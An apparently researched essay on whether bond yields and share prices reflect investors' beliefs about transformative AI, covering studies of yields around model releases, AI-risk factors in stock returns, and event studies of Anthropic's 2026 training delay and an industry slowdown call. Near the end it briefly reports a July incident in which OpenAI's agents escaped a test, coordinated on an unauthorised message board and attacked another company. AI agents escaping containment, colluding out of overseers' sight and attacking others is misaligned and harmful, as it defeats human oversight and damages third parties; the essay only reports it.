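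The November 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues added professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries, which let them estimate real rates where no inflation-linked bonds exist. They also tested whether rates respond to changes in growth forecasts and to bursts of valuable patents, and again found a link. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship. The new version's appendix lists models in which faster growth would leave rates flat or lower them, for example because consumers are short-sighted. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there are different kinds of economic growth, so the kind AI brings may matter as much as the amount.

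There is much less evidence for the other half of the argument, that fear of extinction raises interest rates. Nobody knows how the risk of extinction has changed over time, so nobody can compare it with rates. The best evidence Chow and colleagues found is about how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a genetic test is much more reliable than a forecast about AI, so investors may not react to a forecast the way people react to a test result.

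### Why real rates have doubled since then

On November 23, 2026, the 30-year TIPS yield was 3.19% and the 10-year yield was 2.78%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026) on the German financial site aktiencheck.de. Four days earlier, the US Treasury had auctioned 10-year TIPS at 2.903%, the highest yield at such an auction since 2002. The 30-year yield has risen by about 1.6 percentage points since the end of 2022. In the model, a rise of that size corresponds to the chance of transformative AI by 2043 going from zero to between 20% and 45%. But other things have also affected interest rates over those four years, so the rise doesn't show that investors' expectations about AI changed by that much.

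Other events have also moved yields. The US Federal Reserve's heavy buying of TIPS during the pandemic pushed the 30-year TIPS yield down to −0.6% by the end of 2021, according to *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (Richter, 2026). The yield rose sharply when the purchases stopped. The negative rates of early 2022 were thus partly the result of Fed purchases that had nothing to do with AI timelines. The Fed is now raising its policy rate, which stood at 4% in October 2026, and traders expect another increase on December 9, according to *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026).

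Government debt has also grown to more than $40 trillion. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* reports that the Treasury is selling over $230 billion of long-term bonds a quarter, and that private investors now own about 75% of its debt, up from roughly 50% a decade ago. These buyers care more about price than central banks do, and they want a larger term premium, which is the extra return for holding a long-term bond instead of a series of short-term ones. The simple formula leaves out this premium.

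In this account, AI affects yields through corporate borrowing. Companies issued nearly $1.7 trillion of debt in the first eight months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, and some of that debt is paying for AI. Borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates even if no investor has changed their mind about growth or extinction. According to Asianet Newsable's *US 10-Year Treasury Yield Soars To 24-Year High*, Barclays thought in the autumn that the bond market had not yet priced in the risk of sustained productivity growth. Real yields are also still well below their level at the height of the dot-com boom, when the 10-year TIPS yield reached 4.41%.

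Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tried to separate some of these causes by tracking the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. They estimated it daily with four models of bond prices that remove the term premium, then added up its changes in the three days around each piece of news.

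The natural rate rose by an average of 116 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) from its low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. News about government budgets accounted for 23 basis points of the rise. The rate fell by 23 basis points around Fed meetings and by 28 around 26 releases of AI models. Most of the rise is therefore unexplained, and AI news seems to have pushed the rate down. The data end before the sharp increase of 2026.

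### Yields around model releases

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. Looking at changes in yields around each release avoids having to know what interest rates would be without AI. Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

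The main analysis follows yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. It starts that early partly because outside testers sometimes have a model before the public does, and yields do begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. These long windows overlap, especially in 2025, when there were 16 release dates, so Andrews and Farboodi treat the change in yields on any day as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day.

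Bond yields move for many reasons, so some falls would occur around any 30 dates. Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to measure how unusual the fall around model releases was. They drew random dates, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and calculated the change in yields around them in the same way. They repeated this 5,000 times. If yields fell more around the real dates than around nearly all of the random sets, chance is a poor explanation for the fall.

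The test assumes that releases are randomly timed within a year, which would be wrong if one company's release made its rivals hurry. A time-shift test avoids this assumption by keeping the real release dates, with the gaps between them, and sliding the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that yields behave much the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out every model released after July 7, 2025.

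They then divided the releases into good and bad news about the speed of AI progress. Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events, and one of its questions asks when the first general AI system will be announced. The median forecast moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. The table gives the probability of seeing a change in yields at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for the fact that they tested many bonds at once:

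| Releases | Trading days each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Good news | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Good news | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Bad news | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Bad news | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. The result for all releases together meets that threshold only in the shorter window and only on the permutation test. The result for good news is much stronger. In the shorter window, the change in the forecast also has a correlation of 0.61 with the change in the 10-year TIPS yield, so the more a release brought forward the expected date of general AI, the more yields tended to fall. In the longer window the correlation drops to 0.22, which could easily be chance.

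Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the fall in yields could be explained by a few unusual dates or by other news. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors had a reason unrelated to AI to buy government bonds. Dropping that date, or any other single date, makes little difference. Dropping certain sets of two or three dates makes the fall statistically insignificant, but yields still move in the same direction. The fall also remains at longer maturities when they control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they draw their random comparison dates only from days with Fed meetings, inflation reports, Treasury auctions or big technology conferences.

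The 2025 releases offer another check, because the paper's first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), concentrated on models from 2023 and 2024. They make up more than half of the current sample, and yields again fell around those that were good news.

Christensen and Rudebusch object to such long windows because so much other news can affect yields during them. They use three-day windows and find a smaller effect. The average daily changes they report imply that the 10-year Treasury yield fell by about 99 basis points in total around 26 releases, or just under four per release, and the fall is only marginally significant. The effect is still in the same direction, and unrelated events are less likely to explain it over a shorter window.

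### What the fall would say about beliefs

For a given level of uncertainty, the interest-rate formula gives

Δr = Δp + γΔg,

where Δ means the change in each quantity. Andrews and Farboodi use a version of this to translate yields into beliefs. They compare interest rates for different future periods, which lets them separate changes in uncertainty from everything else, and find that uncertainty explains very little.

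That leaves p, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, and g, expected yearly growth. The average release corresponds to a fall of 0.098 percentage points in p if g stays the same, or a fall of 0.049 points in g if p stays the same. The second number is half the first because γ is set at 2. Any combination of changes in p and g with the same total effect on yields would fit equally well.

An extreme outcome here means either extinction or unlimited abundance. Taken literally, a fall in p means that each new model made investors think extinction was less likely, unlimited abundance was less likely, or both. But long-dated ordinary Treasuries also became more expensive relative to TIPS with the same maturity, and a change in the chance of extinction alone cannot move the relative price of two bonds that pay on the same day. At least some of the fall must have another cause, possibly lower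 expected inflation.

The totals are also hard to believe. Over 30 releases, investors' estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by a total of 2.93 percentage points. It would have had to start at 2.93% or more, nearly three times the 1% minimum implied by Hubinger's estimate. Alternatively, investors would have cut their forecast of yearly growth by 1.47 percentage points, most of the 1.8% that Chow and colleagues treat as normal. Beliefs could have moved back between releases, but Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large.

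Bond yields are hard to interpret. The September 2025 and current versions of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* both report that yields fell. The blog Marginal Revolution introduced the earlier version with a one-word answer to its title: "No". The current version concludes that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI.

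### Other reasons for yields to fall

Good news about AI could lower bond yields even if no one becomes more pessimistic about growth. In a model by Caleb Maresca, publicised by Marginal Revolution, yields fall only slightly, at every maturity, because the gains from AI go mainly to owners of risky assets. Different assumptions can reverse the effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that people's wealth when AI arrives will determine how much automated labour they control, and finds that interest rates rise substantially beforehand.

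Ricardo Caballero's explanation for lower yields is a savings glut. Rich people save a larger share of their income than others do, so if an AI boom makes shareholders richer, saving rises, some of it goes into safe bonds, and yields fall. This is the more optimistic of the two explanations based on inequality, because everyone's consumption can rise.

Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would make government debt safer because tax revenue would rise much more than spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that if growth were faster by the same amount, the market value of existing debt would rise by $1.3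 trillion, or about 4%. They say this would lower yields by about 70 basis points, although their notes put the figure at 101. Either way, a very small improvement in expected growth would be enough to explain what happened around the releases.

This theory is the easiest of the three to test, and the evidence so far does not favor it. If the government had become less likely to default, insurance against its default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear pattern in the price of five-year insurance, even though five-year yields fell. Corporate bond yields also fell. Christensen and Rudebusch note that the theory works through the term premium and the convenience of holding Treasuries, so it would not explain why their estimates of the natural rate fell too. They find no support for any of the proposed explanations in data on saving or in surveys of inflation forecasts.

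None of the three explains why yields fall on good news but do not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 points around the good-news releases, but also by 0.5 points around the supposedly disappointing ones. This is only a partial answer, because the forecast had passed 95% by the autumn of 2023 and could hardly rise further.

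### Open and closed models

The four developers in the main sample keep their best models private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) also covers open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Its sample has 47 releases, 24 of closed models and 23 of open ones.

The 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points below its trend fifteen trading days after the release of a closed model, and 11 to 15 basis points above it after the release of an open one. The two effects nearly cancel out when all the releases are pooled. The rise after open models is harder to distinguish from chance, but the difference between the two groups is well supported and also appears in TIPS and corporate bonds.

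Investors might think that open releases make catastrophe more likely and closed ones make it less likely, because nobody can recall an open model or repair its safeguards centrally. Björkegren considers this possible. But open models could also raise yields because many more companies can build on them and want to borrow money to do so. He finds no consistent difference by model quality, distance from the best available model, or whether an open model is Chinese.

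His result makes the large totals in the previous calculation look less alarming, since yields are roughly unchanged after a broader set of AI news. It also makes it harder to believe that yields are responding to AI capabilities themselves, because open and closed models use much the same technology and forecasts of general AI moved similarly around both.

### Whether low rates mean low risk

Chow and colleagues argued that either transformative AI was a long way off, as markets implied, or investors could make a fortune by betting against the markets. In early 2023 private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, which would lose 12% of their value if all interest rates rose by three percentage points. Even if only bonds with maturities of more than ten years were affected, the loss would be about $1 trillion. It seems unlikely that every hedge fund would overlook such an opportunity.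 If Andrews and Farboodi are right, bond traders also appear to pay some attention to AI.

This is a good argument against very short timelines, but a weak one against a small risk of catastrophe. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would add only ten basis points to interest rates. In August 2026, the Treasury briefly moved 30-year yields by nine basis points when it announced that it would buy back more of its long-term bonds (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). Even in a perfectly efficient market, no one could detect such a small risk from the level of rates.

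Markets could also be wrong. In March 2026, Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, explained why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet appeared in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*). Investors who disagree with the market can short long-term bonds, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written that he made such a bet.

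Anyone who followed the essay's advice has probably made money. The essay mentions a fund of long-term TIPS that loses about 20% for each percentage point that yields rise, so the increase since 2022 would have cut the fund's price by roughly 30%, not counting the interest and inflation payments that a short seller has to cover. But the main known causes of the increase are debt, inflation and the Fed. A trader can profit from a forecast about AI even if the forecast is wrong, which is one reason profits in this market are poor evidence about AI.

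The bet can also bankrupt a fund in the first year, even if the fund is right about the next ten. *US-Staatsanleihen* calculates that a 30-year bond paying 5.37% loses about 13% of its value if its yield rises by one percentage point. By the same calculation, the bond gains about 16.5% if its yield falls by one point, and the short seller loses that amount. A fund that had put up 15% of the bond's value as collateral would lose all of it and go bankrupt unless it could find more money.

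A bet on extinction also depends on other investors becoming frightened while markets are still open. Chow and colleagues reply that this defeats the bet only if AI takes over very suddenly and investors fail to see it coming. But even a gradual takeover does not guarantee a profit, because investors may misread the warning signs or disagree about them until the end. Someone who bets on explosive growth can collect during years of boom. Low rates are therefore better evidence that investors do not expect a boom than that they do not expect a disaster.

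Borrowing money to spend now works even if other investors never change their minds. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon could borrow to pay for safety research. In their example, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year expects to repay only half of an interest-free loan. At a 1% yearly chance, the advantage is only about one percentage point of interest, and most people without collateral pay more than one point above the government's rate. Some people who fear a catastrophe may also prefer to plan for the futures in which they survive. To affect yields, the people who are worried enough to borrow heavily and rich enough to do it cheaply would have to move a market in which investors hold $31.8 trillion of Treasuries.

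## What share prices show

Share prices may contain information about AI risk that government bond yields lack, because companies differ in their exposure to AI, while all holders of a government bond depend on the same economy. Researchers can look for this information by checking whether more exposed shares have earned higher returns over the years, or by measuring how prices move when news arrives. These methods could detect fear of disasters that would ruin some companies and spare others, but they are not much use for detecting fear of extinction, which would lower the value of most shares by similar amounts.

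### Ten years of news about AI risk

Investors can diversify away a risk that hurts only one company, so they should demand a risk premium, or extra expected return, only for shares that do badly when many companies suffer at once. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) looked for such premiums in American shares, using newspaper coverage to track AI risk.

Shen started with 387,051 articles that The Wall Street Journal published from 2016 to 2025, and kept those that contained at least one term from a list about AI and one from a list about risk. That left 7,787 articles. Such articles made up 0.3% of the newspaper's output in 2016 and 7.7% in 2025.

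A statistical model then found 18 topics in these articles, each a group of words that tend to occur together. An article can mix several topics, so a story about a data centre might be partly about investment and partly about electricity. Some articles mention AI and risk without connecting them. Shen therefore read 20 leading articles from each topic, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a second reader, and dropped the four topics in which fewer than five of the 20 described a real or possible harm from AI.

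Shen then sorted the other 14 topics by type of risk, using the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 1,725 risks. Shen used software to score how close each topic's most common words were in meaning to the catalogue's definitions. Most writing about AI risk has some words in common, so Shen measured each score against 5,000 scores for randomly chosen words and set the weaker matches to zero.

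This gives a daily factor for each domain g:

F(g, t) = Σ θ(d, k) × p(k, g).

The sum covers every article d published on day t and every topic k. θ is the share of the article that belongs to the topic, and p is the share of the topic that belongs to the domain. If half of an article belongs to a topic, and 36% of that topic belongs to the misinformation domain, the article adds 0.18 to that day's misinformation factor.

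Only four domains got any weight: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. No topic gave any weight to AI system safety, the domain that includes severe failures of the systems themselves. The study therefore has no factor for the danger that worries Hubinger and does not directly test whether investors price catastrophic risk. The Journal did write about that danger, and one of Shen's sample headlines is about an AI pioneer who still fears human extinction. But such articles did not form a separate topic matching the catalogue's definition, so any weight they have goes to the other four factors.

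Investors should respond only to news they did not expect, so Shen predicted each day's factor from the day before and kept only the prediction error. Shen then used three months of daily returns to estimate each share's beta, which is how strongly it tends to move with these surprises. At the end of each month, Shen sorted the shares into five groups by beta and calculated the profit from buying the top group and betting against the bottom one for the following month. The test ran for 105 months, from April 2017 to December 2025.

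For misinformation, the top group beat the bottom one by 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or 6% to 7% a year, after adjusting for the market and other known influences on returns, such as company size. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.43% a month, which could easily be chance. Of the five adjusted estimates, called alphas, two are statistically significant at the usual 5% level and the other three only at the looser 10% level.

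A second method gives stronger results. Each month, it estimates how much extra return came with each unit of beta across some 3,700 shares. The estimate for misinformation is positive and significant in all 30 versions that Shen ran, but none of the 90 estimates for the other three domains is both positive and significant. The 30 versions use the same returns and articles, so they are not 30 separate confirmations.

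The gap in beta between the top and bottom groups also hardly lasted. It was 0.092 when Shen formed the groups and 0.004 in the following month, although the five groups stayed in the same order. Some shrinkage is normal, since a few shares always reach the top group by luck. But it is hard to see why investors would demand half a percent a month for an exposure that nearly disappears once they own the shares.

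Shen attributes the premium to uncertainty about policy rather than to false information as such. All of the factor's weight comes from one topic, which covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. Its peaks coincide with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, the White House's executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that governments signed in 2023. Shen interprets a burst of such coverage as a sign that companies are learning what the rules will be. On this view, shares that gain at those times offer little protection when policy is unclear, so investors want a higher return for holding them. The companies with high betas also tend to grow their assets quickly, and earlier research found that uncertainty about policy discourages investment.

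This is plausible, but the factor measures how much the Journal wrote, not whether the news was reassuring. A new law, for example, can create uncertainty as well as reduce it. Shen had expected misinformation to be the most likely of the seven domains to carry a premium, but offered the explanation only after seeing the results. The premium also appears in data that stop in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so it cannot be mainly a response to the models that now alarm their own developers.

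Malicious use is the closest of the four domains to an AI-assisted terrorist attack, and exposure to it earned no reliable premium. Of 75 alphas, five were significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce seven or eight on average. This is weak evidence that investors ignore misuse, for two reasons. First, the factor peaks with news about surveillance, autonomous weapons and drone warfare in Ukraine, which is bad for some companies and good for others. Second, a month after the shares were sorted by exposure, the group ranked most exposed had slightly lower betas than the group ranked least exposed, so the test did not really compare exposed companies with sheltered ones.

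### Anthropic delays a model

Single events avoid some of these problems because the news and its timing are known. On Monday, November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei announced that the company would postpone the start of training for its next model from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

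Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. The company also planned to try a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one. In the same essay, Amodei asked lawmakers to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, and independent testing across the whole industry.

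One company's shares rose 15.9% in a day, from $91.88 to $106.45, just after it told investors that its next product would be late. This added about $190 billion to its market value.

An event study compares a price's move around a piece of news with its normal moves. In the simplest version, the return on the market stands in for what the share would have done without the news. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), which leaves an abnormal return of

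15.86% − 1.45% = 14.41%.

This assumes that Anthropic's shares normally move one for one with the Nasdaq, but volatile technology shares often move more. If Anthropic's shares tend to rise twice as much as the index, the abnormal return is 13.0%, and if three times as much, it is 11.5%. Researchers usually estimate this ratio from several months of earlier prices, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only seven sessions, counting November 30.

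The table shows the whole price history up to December 4. The first day's close comes from Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*, the falls of November 23 and 24 from finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026), and the December changes from *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) on aktiencheck.de. Approximate figures are calculated from the other prices and percentages these outlets reported.

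| Date | Closing price | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | $97.17 | +17% from the offer price |
| November 20 | about $89 | about −9% |
| November 23 | about $88 | −1.4% |
| November 24 | about $82 | −6.6% |
| November 25 | about $83 | about +1% |
| November 27 | $91.88 | +11.0% |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +15.9% |
| December 1 | about $111 | +4.1% |
| December 2 | about $112 | +0.9% |
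| December 3 | $121.04 | +8.3% |
| December 4 | $126.00 | +4.1% |

The first day's change is measured from a price that the company and its bankers had set, so only five ordinary daily changes came before the announcement. Their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, was 7.7 percentage points. On the usual test for comparing one new observation with five old ones, a change as unusual as 15.9% would turn up about 12% of the time even if nothing special had happened. The shares would have had to rise by nearly 23% to pass the 5% threshold. With so little history the test is crude, but it gives an idea of how unsettled the price was. Peter Andersen, a fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, thought that the shares had probably come to market overpriced and that investors were still finding out what they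 were worth.

### What else happened that day

Anthropic's shares had already begun to recover before the announcement. By the previous Friday, they had gained 24% from their November 25 low of $73.85. Part of Monday's rise may have been a continuation of that recovery, as bargain hunters bought a share that had recently traded below its offer price.

The index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at Monday's close, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the delay. MarketBeat reported that Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, expected Anthropic's revenue to reach an annual rate of $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. MarketBeat's automated summary listed the index inclusion and the revenue estimate as good news for the shares and the delay as bad news.

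Reuters also reported on Monday that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, following weekend rumours that the company had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Such a discovery is publicity for the capability of Anthropic's models. The news moved other shares too, with Cloudflare rising 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*.

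Nolan reports that the shares jumped roughly 7% at the opening bell, following the announcement. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) puts the opening price at $96.71, 5.3% above Friday's close. The shares then climbed another 10% before the end of the day. If investors had digested the announcement by the time trading began, it can account for at most a third to a half of the day's gain, and the opening price also reflected the weekend's rumours. But Amodei's essay ran to more than 4,000 words, and some investors may have needed longer to decide what it meant.

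Even the part of the share-price move that was due to the announcement has several possible explanations. Investors may have thought that only a company confident of its lead would slow down, or that customers and regulators would reward it for doing so. They may also have welcomed the proposed law because it would hold back competitors. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, had made a similar point about the industry's safety warnings in September, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were now large enough to shape regulation and use it to prevent competition. According to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another article on aktiencheck.de, outsiders cannot tell which factor was decisive.

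The size of the move makes only one explanation unlikely, which is that the risk of catastrophe fell. If investors believe that a company has a probability p of being wiped out, and then learn that the danger has gone completely, its value should rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p). For a rise of 14.4%, p would have to be 12.6%, so investors would have to have thought that Anthropic had about a one-in-eight chance of destroying itself and that a six-week delay removed that risk entirely. By comparison, in the worked example at the start, halving a 0.1% chance of disaster was worth about 0.05% of the company's value to its owners.

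The cost of the delay is just as hard to detect. If the delay pushes every future profit back by six weeks and investors discount those profits at 10% a year, the shares should lose a little over 1%. They could lose more if a rival used the time to overtake Anthropic, but a loss of a few percent would be hard to distinguish from daily changes of the size in the table. The evidence therefore rules out little beyond a collapse in the share price on the news. It does not support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down for safety, or establish that they reward one.

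The shares have kept rising since. They closed at $126.00 on December 4, up 37% in a week. From November 27 to December 3 they gained 31.7%, while the Nasdaq-100 index gained 3.3%. *Why Anthropic Stock Surged This Week* (finanzen.at, 2026) attributes the gain to the encryption research and favourable reports from analysts. The largest rise after Monday came on Thursday, when eight big technology companies, including Anthropic, backed a faster move to quantum-safe encryption. On Friday The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $111.52 and then recovered to a record, while most other AI shares dropped.

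So Monday's gain outlasted the index funds' buying. But each new event makes it harder to tell how much the delay contributed. On December 15, earlier investors will be able to sell up to 303 million shares, which may move the price again for reasons unrelated to safety.

Averaging over many announcements would help, since unrelated news tends to cancel out. If a mature company's share price typically moves 2% a day for other reasons, researchers would need about 6,400 independent announcements to detect an effect of 0.05%, but only 16 to detect an effect of 1%. Researchers could eventually use event studies to find out whether safety decisions noticeably affect profits, but are very unlikely to detect a small change in the risk of catastrophe this way.

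### The call for a slowdown

In an essay on Saturday, September 12, Amodei had already called for the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed with him. When markets opened on Monday, investors had to react to a possible slowdown by several leading developers at once, which would matter far more to the industry than a six-week delay at one company.

Among chipmakers, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). South Korea's main index fell 3.3% and the Nasdaq 0.8%, according to CNA's *Tech stocks slide on AI slowdown talks*. Shares in companies that supply data centres with power also fell, with Bloom Energy down 8.9% and GE Vernova 7.6% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*.

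Shares in some of the companies that buy the chips rose. By late morning Alphabet had gained almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon had lost 1.6% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Luria's explanation was that these companies would keep building data centres if AI kept improving quickly, and could otherwise stop and collect the profits from the ones they had. A slowdown would cut their spending and therefore the chipmakers' revenue.

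This pattern suggests that investors mostly worked out which companies would spend less money and which would receive less. If Amodei's warning had made them expect a catastrophe, Alphabet and Microsoft should have fallen along with Nvidia. If they had concluded that a slowdown would make the world safer, that alone should have lifted all these shares, including Nvidia's.

Shares in cybersecurity companies did respond to the danger. CrowdStrike rose 15%, Palo Alto Networks 13% and Zscaler more than 15%, according to Exame's *A aposta de US$ 1 trilhão da IA enfrenta seu primeiro teste* (2026). Amodei had warned that AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and anyone who believed even part of that could expect companies to spend more on protection. Fear of hacking does not explain the whole rise,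 because other software shares also rallied that day, perhaps because slower progress in AI would give software companies more time to adapt. Still, this is the clearest sign in share prices that investors take some AI dangers seriously, in this case harm that people would survive and would pay to prevent.

The chip index's fall of almost 6% cannot be turned into a probability of a slowdown. It would fit a 12% chance of a slowdown that cuts the value of chip shares by half, or a 60% chance of one that cuts it by a tenth. Several analysts thought a slowdown was unlikely. Luria noted that the developers had not announced any halt to training. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers told Reuters that share prices would have been much lower if people expected AI spending to stop.

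Even the fall is hard to attribute, because other news could also have caused it. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year Treasuries had reached 5%, and traders were expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. All of these are bad for shares in general, but they are a less convincing explanation for why chipmakers and their largest customers moved in opposite directions.

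Prices also changed quickly. Meta was down more than 1.4% in Reuters' early report and up by about as much by late morning. A researcher would have drawn a different conclusion about Meta depending on the hour they chose.

The November announcement provides a useful comparison. It involved an actual delay, although a short one at a single company:

| Share or index | September 14 (call for a slowdown) | November 30 (Anthropic's delay) |
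|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | −0.8% | +1.45% |
| Philadelphia chip index | almost −6% | +2.7% |
| Nvidia | −3% | +1.4% |
| Alphabet | almost +2% (late morning) | +7.4% |
| Palo Alto Networks | +13% | +10.1% |
| CrowdStrike | +15% | +8.3% |

Chip shares fell when Amodei proposed a slowdown and rose when his company began one. By then, investors may have decided that talk of slowing the industry would not reduce chip orders. Or a six-week slowdown at one developer may be too small to matter to Nvidia, whose other customers were still buying. Alphabet's rise on November 30 has two opposite explanations, because the company is both one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and one of its main rivals. Alphabet would gain if Anthropic's value increased, but it would also gain from extra time to catch up.

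### The break-in at Hugging Face

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed in September, so investors looking for a substitute looked at their backers. SoftBank, a Japanese group with a large stake in OpenAI, fell 11% on September 14. But Altman had just said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, so the fall reflects both a possible slowdown and a longer wait before SoftBank could easily sell its stake. Shares in Amazon and Alphabet, Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders, moved in opposite directions that morning.

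The same difficulty arises with the most serious AI accident so far, the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. On July 22, the first full trading day after the news came out, the S&P 500 fell 0.14% and the Nasdaq 0.56%. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower as investors await technology earnings*, attributed the falls to nervousness before technology companies' earnings and to rising oil prices. The chip index rose, but software shares fell.

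Investors may have thought the break-in harmed OpenAI even if its backers' share prices barely moved. Suppose a backer has a tenth of its value in OpenAI and the break-in made OpenAI worth 5% less. The backer's shares should fall by half a percent, which is well within an ordinary day's movement. Microsoft's other businesses are so large that the effect on its shares could be smaller still.

Investors also learned about the accident in stages, which complicates an event study because it needs a single date on which the market found out. The evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that around 700 had taken part in the attack. California did not sue OpenAI until November.

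The break-in eventually affected prices. Amodei used it as a central argument for slowing down in his September essay, after which chip shares fell and cybersecurity shares jumped. Investors had known for almost two months that AI agents could escape from a test and attack another company, but they reacted strongly once the heads of the largest AI companies suggested that this might change how much the industry spent. This is consistent with share prices that track future profits closely and respond to danger only when it threatens those profits.

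### Three Mile Island and the cost to rivals

Nuclear power offers a better natural experiment. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Many American electric utilities had been listed for decades by then, and only some of them had nuclear plants. Researchers could use each company's price history to estimate its normal returns and compare the two groups over the same days. Anything that affected all utilities, such as a change in interest rates, largely drops out of that comparison.

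*The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices* (Hill and Schneeweis, 1983) found that shares in utilities with nuclear plants lost more value than shares in those without. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) also found that losses spread beyond the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, to other companies that relied on nuclear power.

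These other companies had no accident to clean up, but their shareholders had reason to expect stricter rules, longer shutdowns and more expensive construction. General Public Utilities' undamaged second reactor on the site did not restart until 1985. The studies therefore mostly measure the expected cost of society's response to the accident, not how much harm a worse meltdown would have done to the people living nearby.

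AI developers resemble the nuclear utilities in that an accident at one company could bring regulation on all of them. If an accident at OpenAI led Congress to require approval for every new model, Anthropic and Google would need it too. But utilities in 1979 served their own territories, so a frightened customer in Pennsylvania could not switch to a company in Ohio. AI customers can switch much more easily, so an accident at one developer might send business to its rivals. Anthropic's record close on December 4, after the report about OpenAI's missed revenue targets, suggests that investors see the two companies as competitors for the same money. Unlike a missed target, however, a serious accident would probably lead to new regulation.

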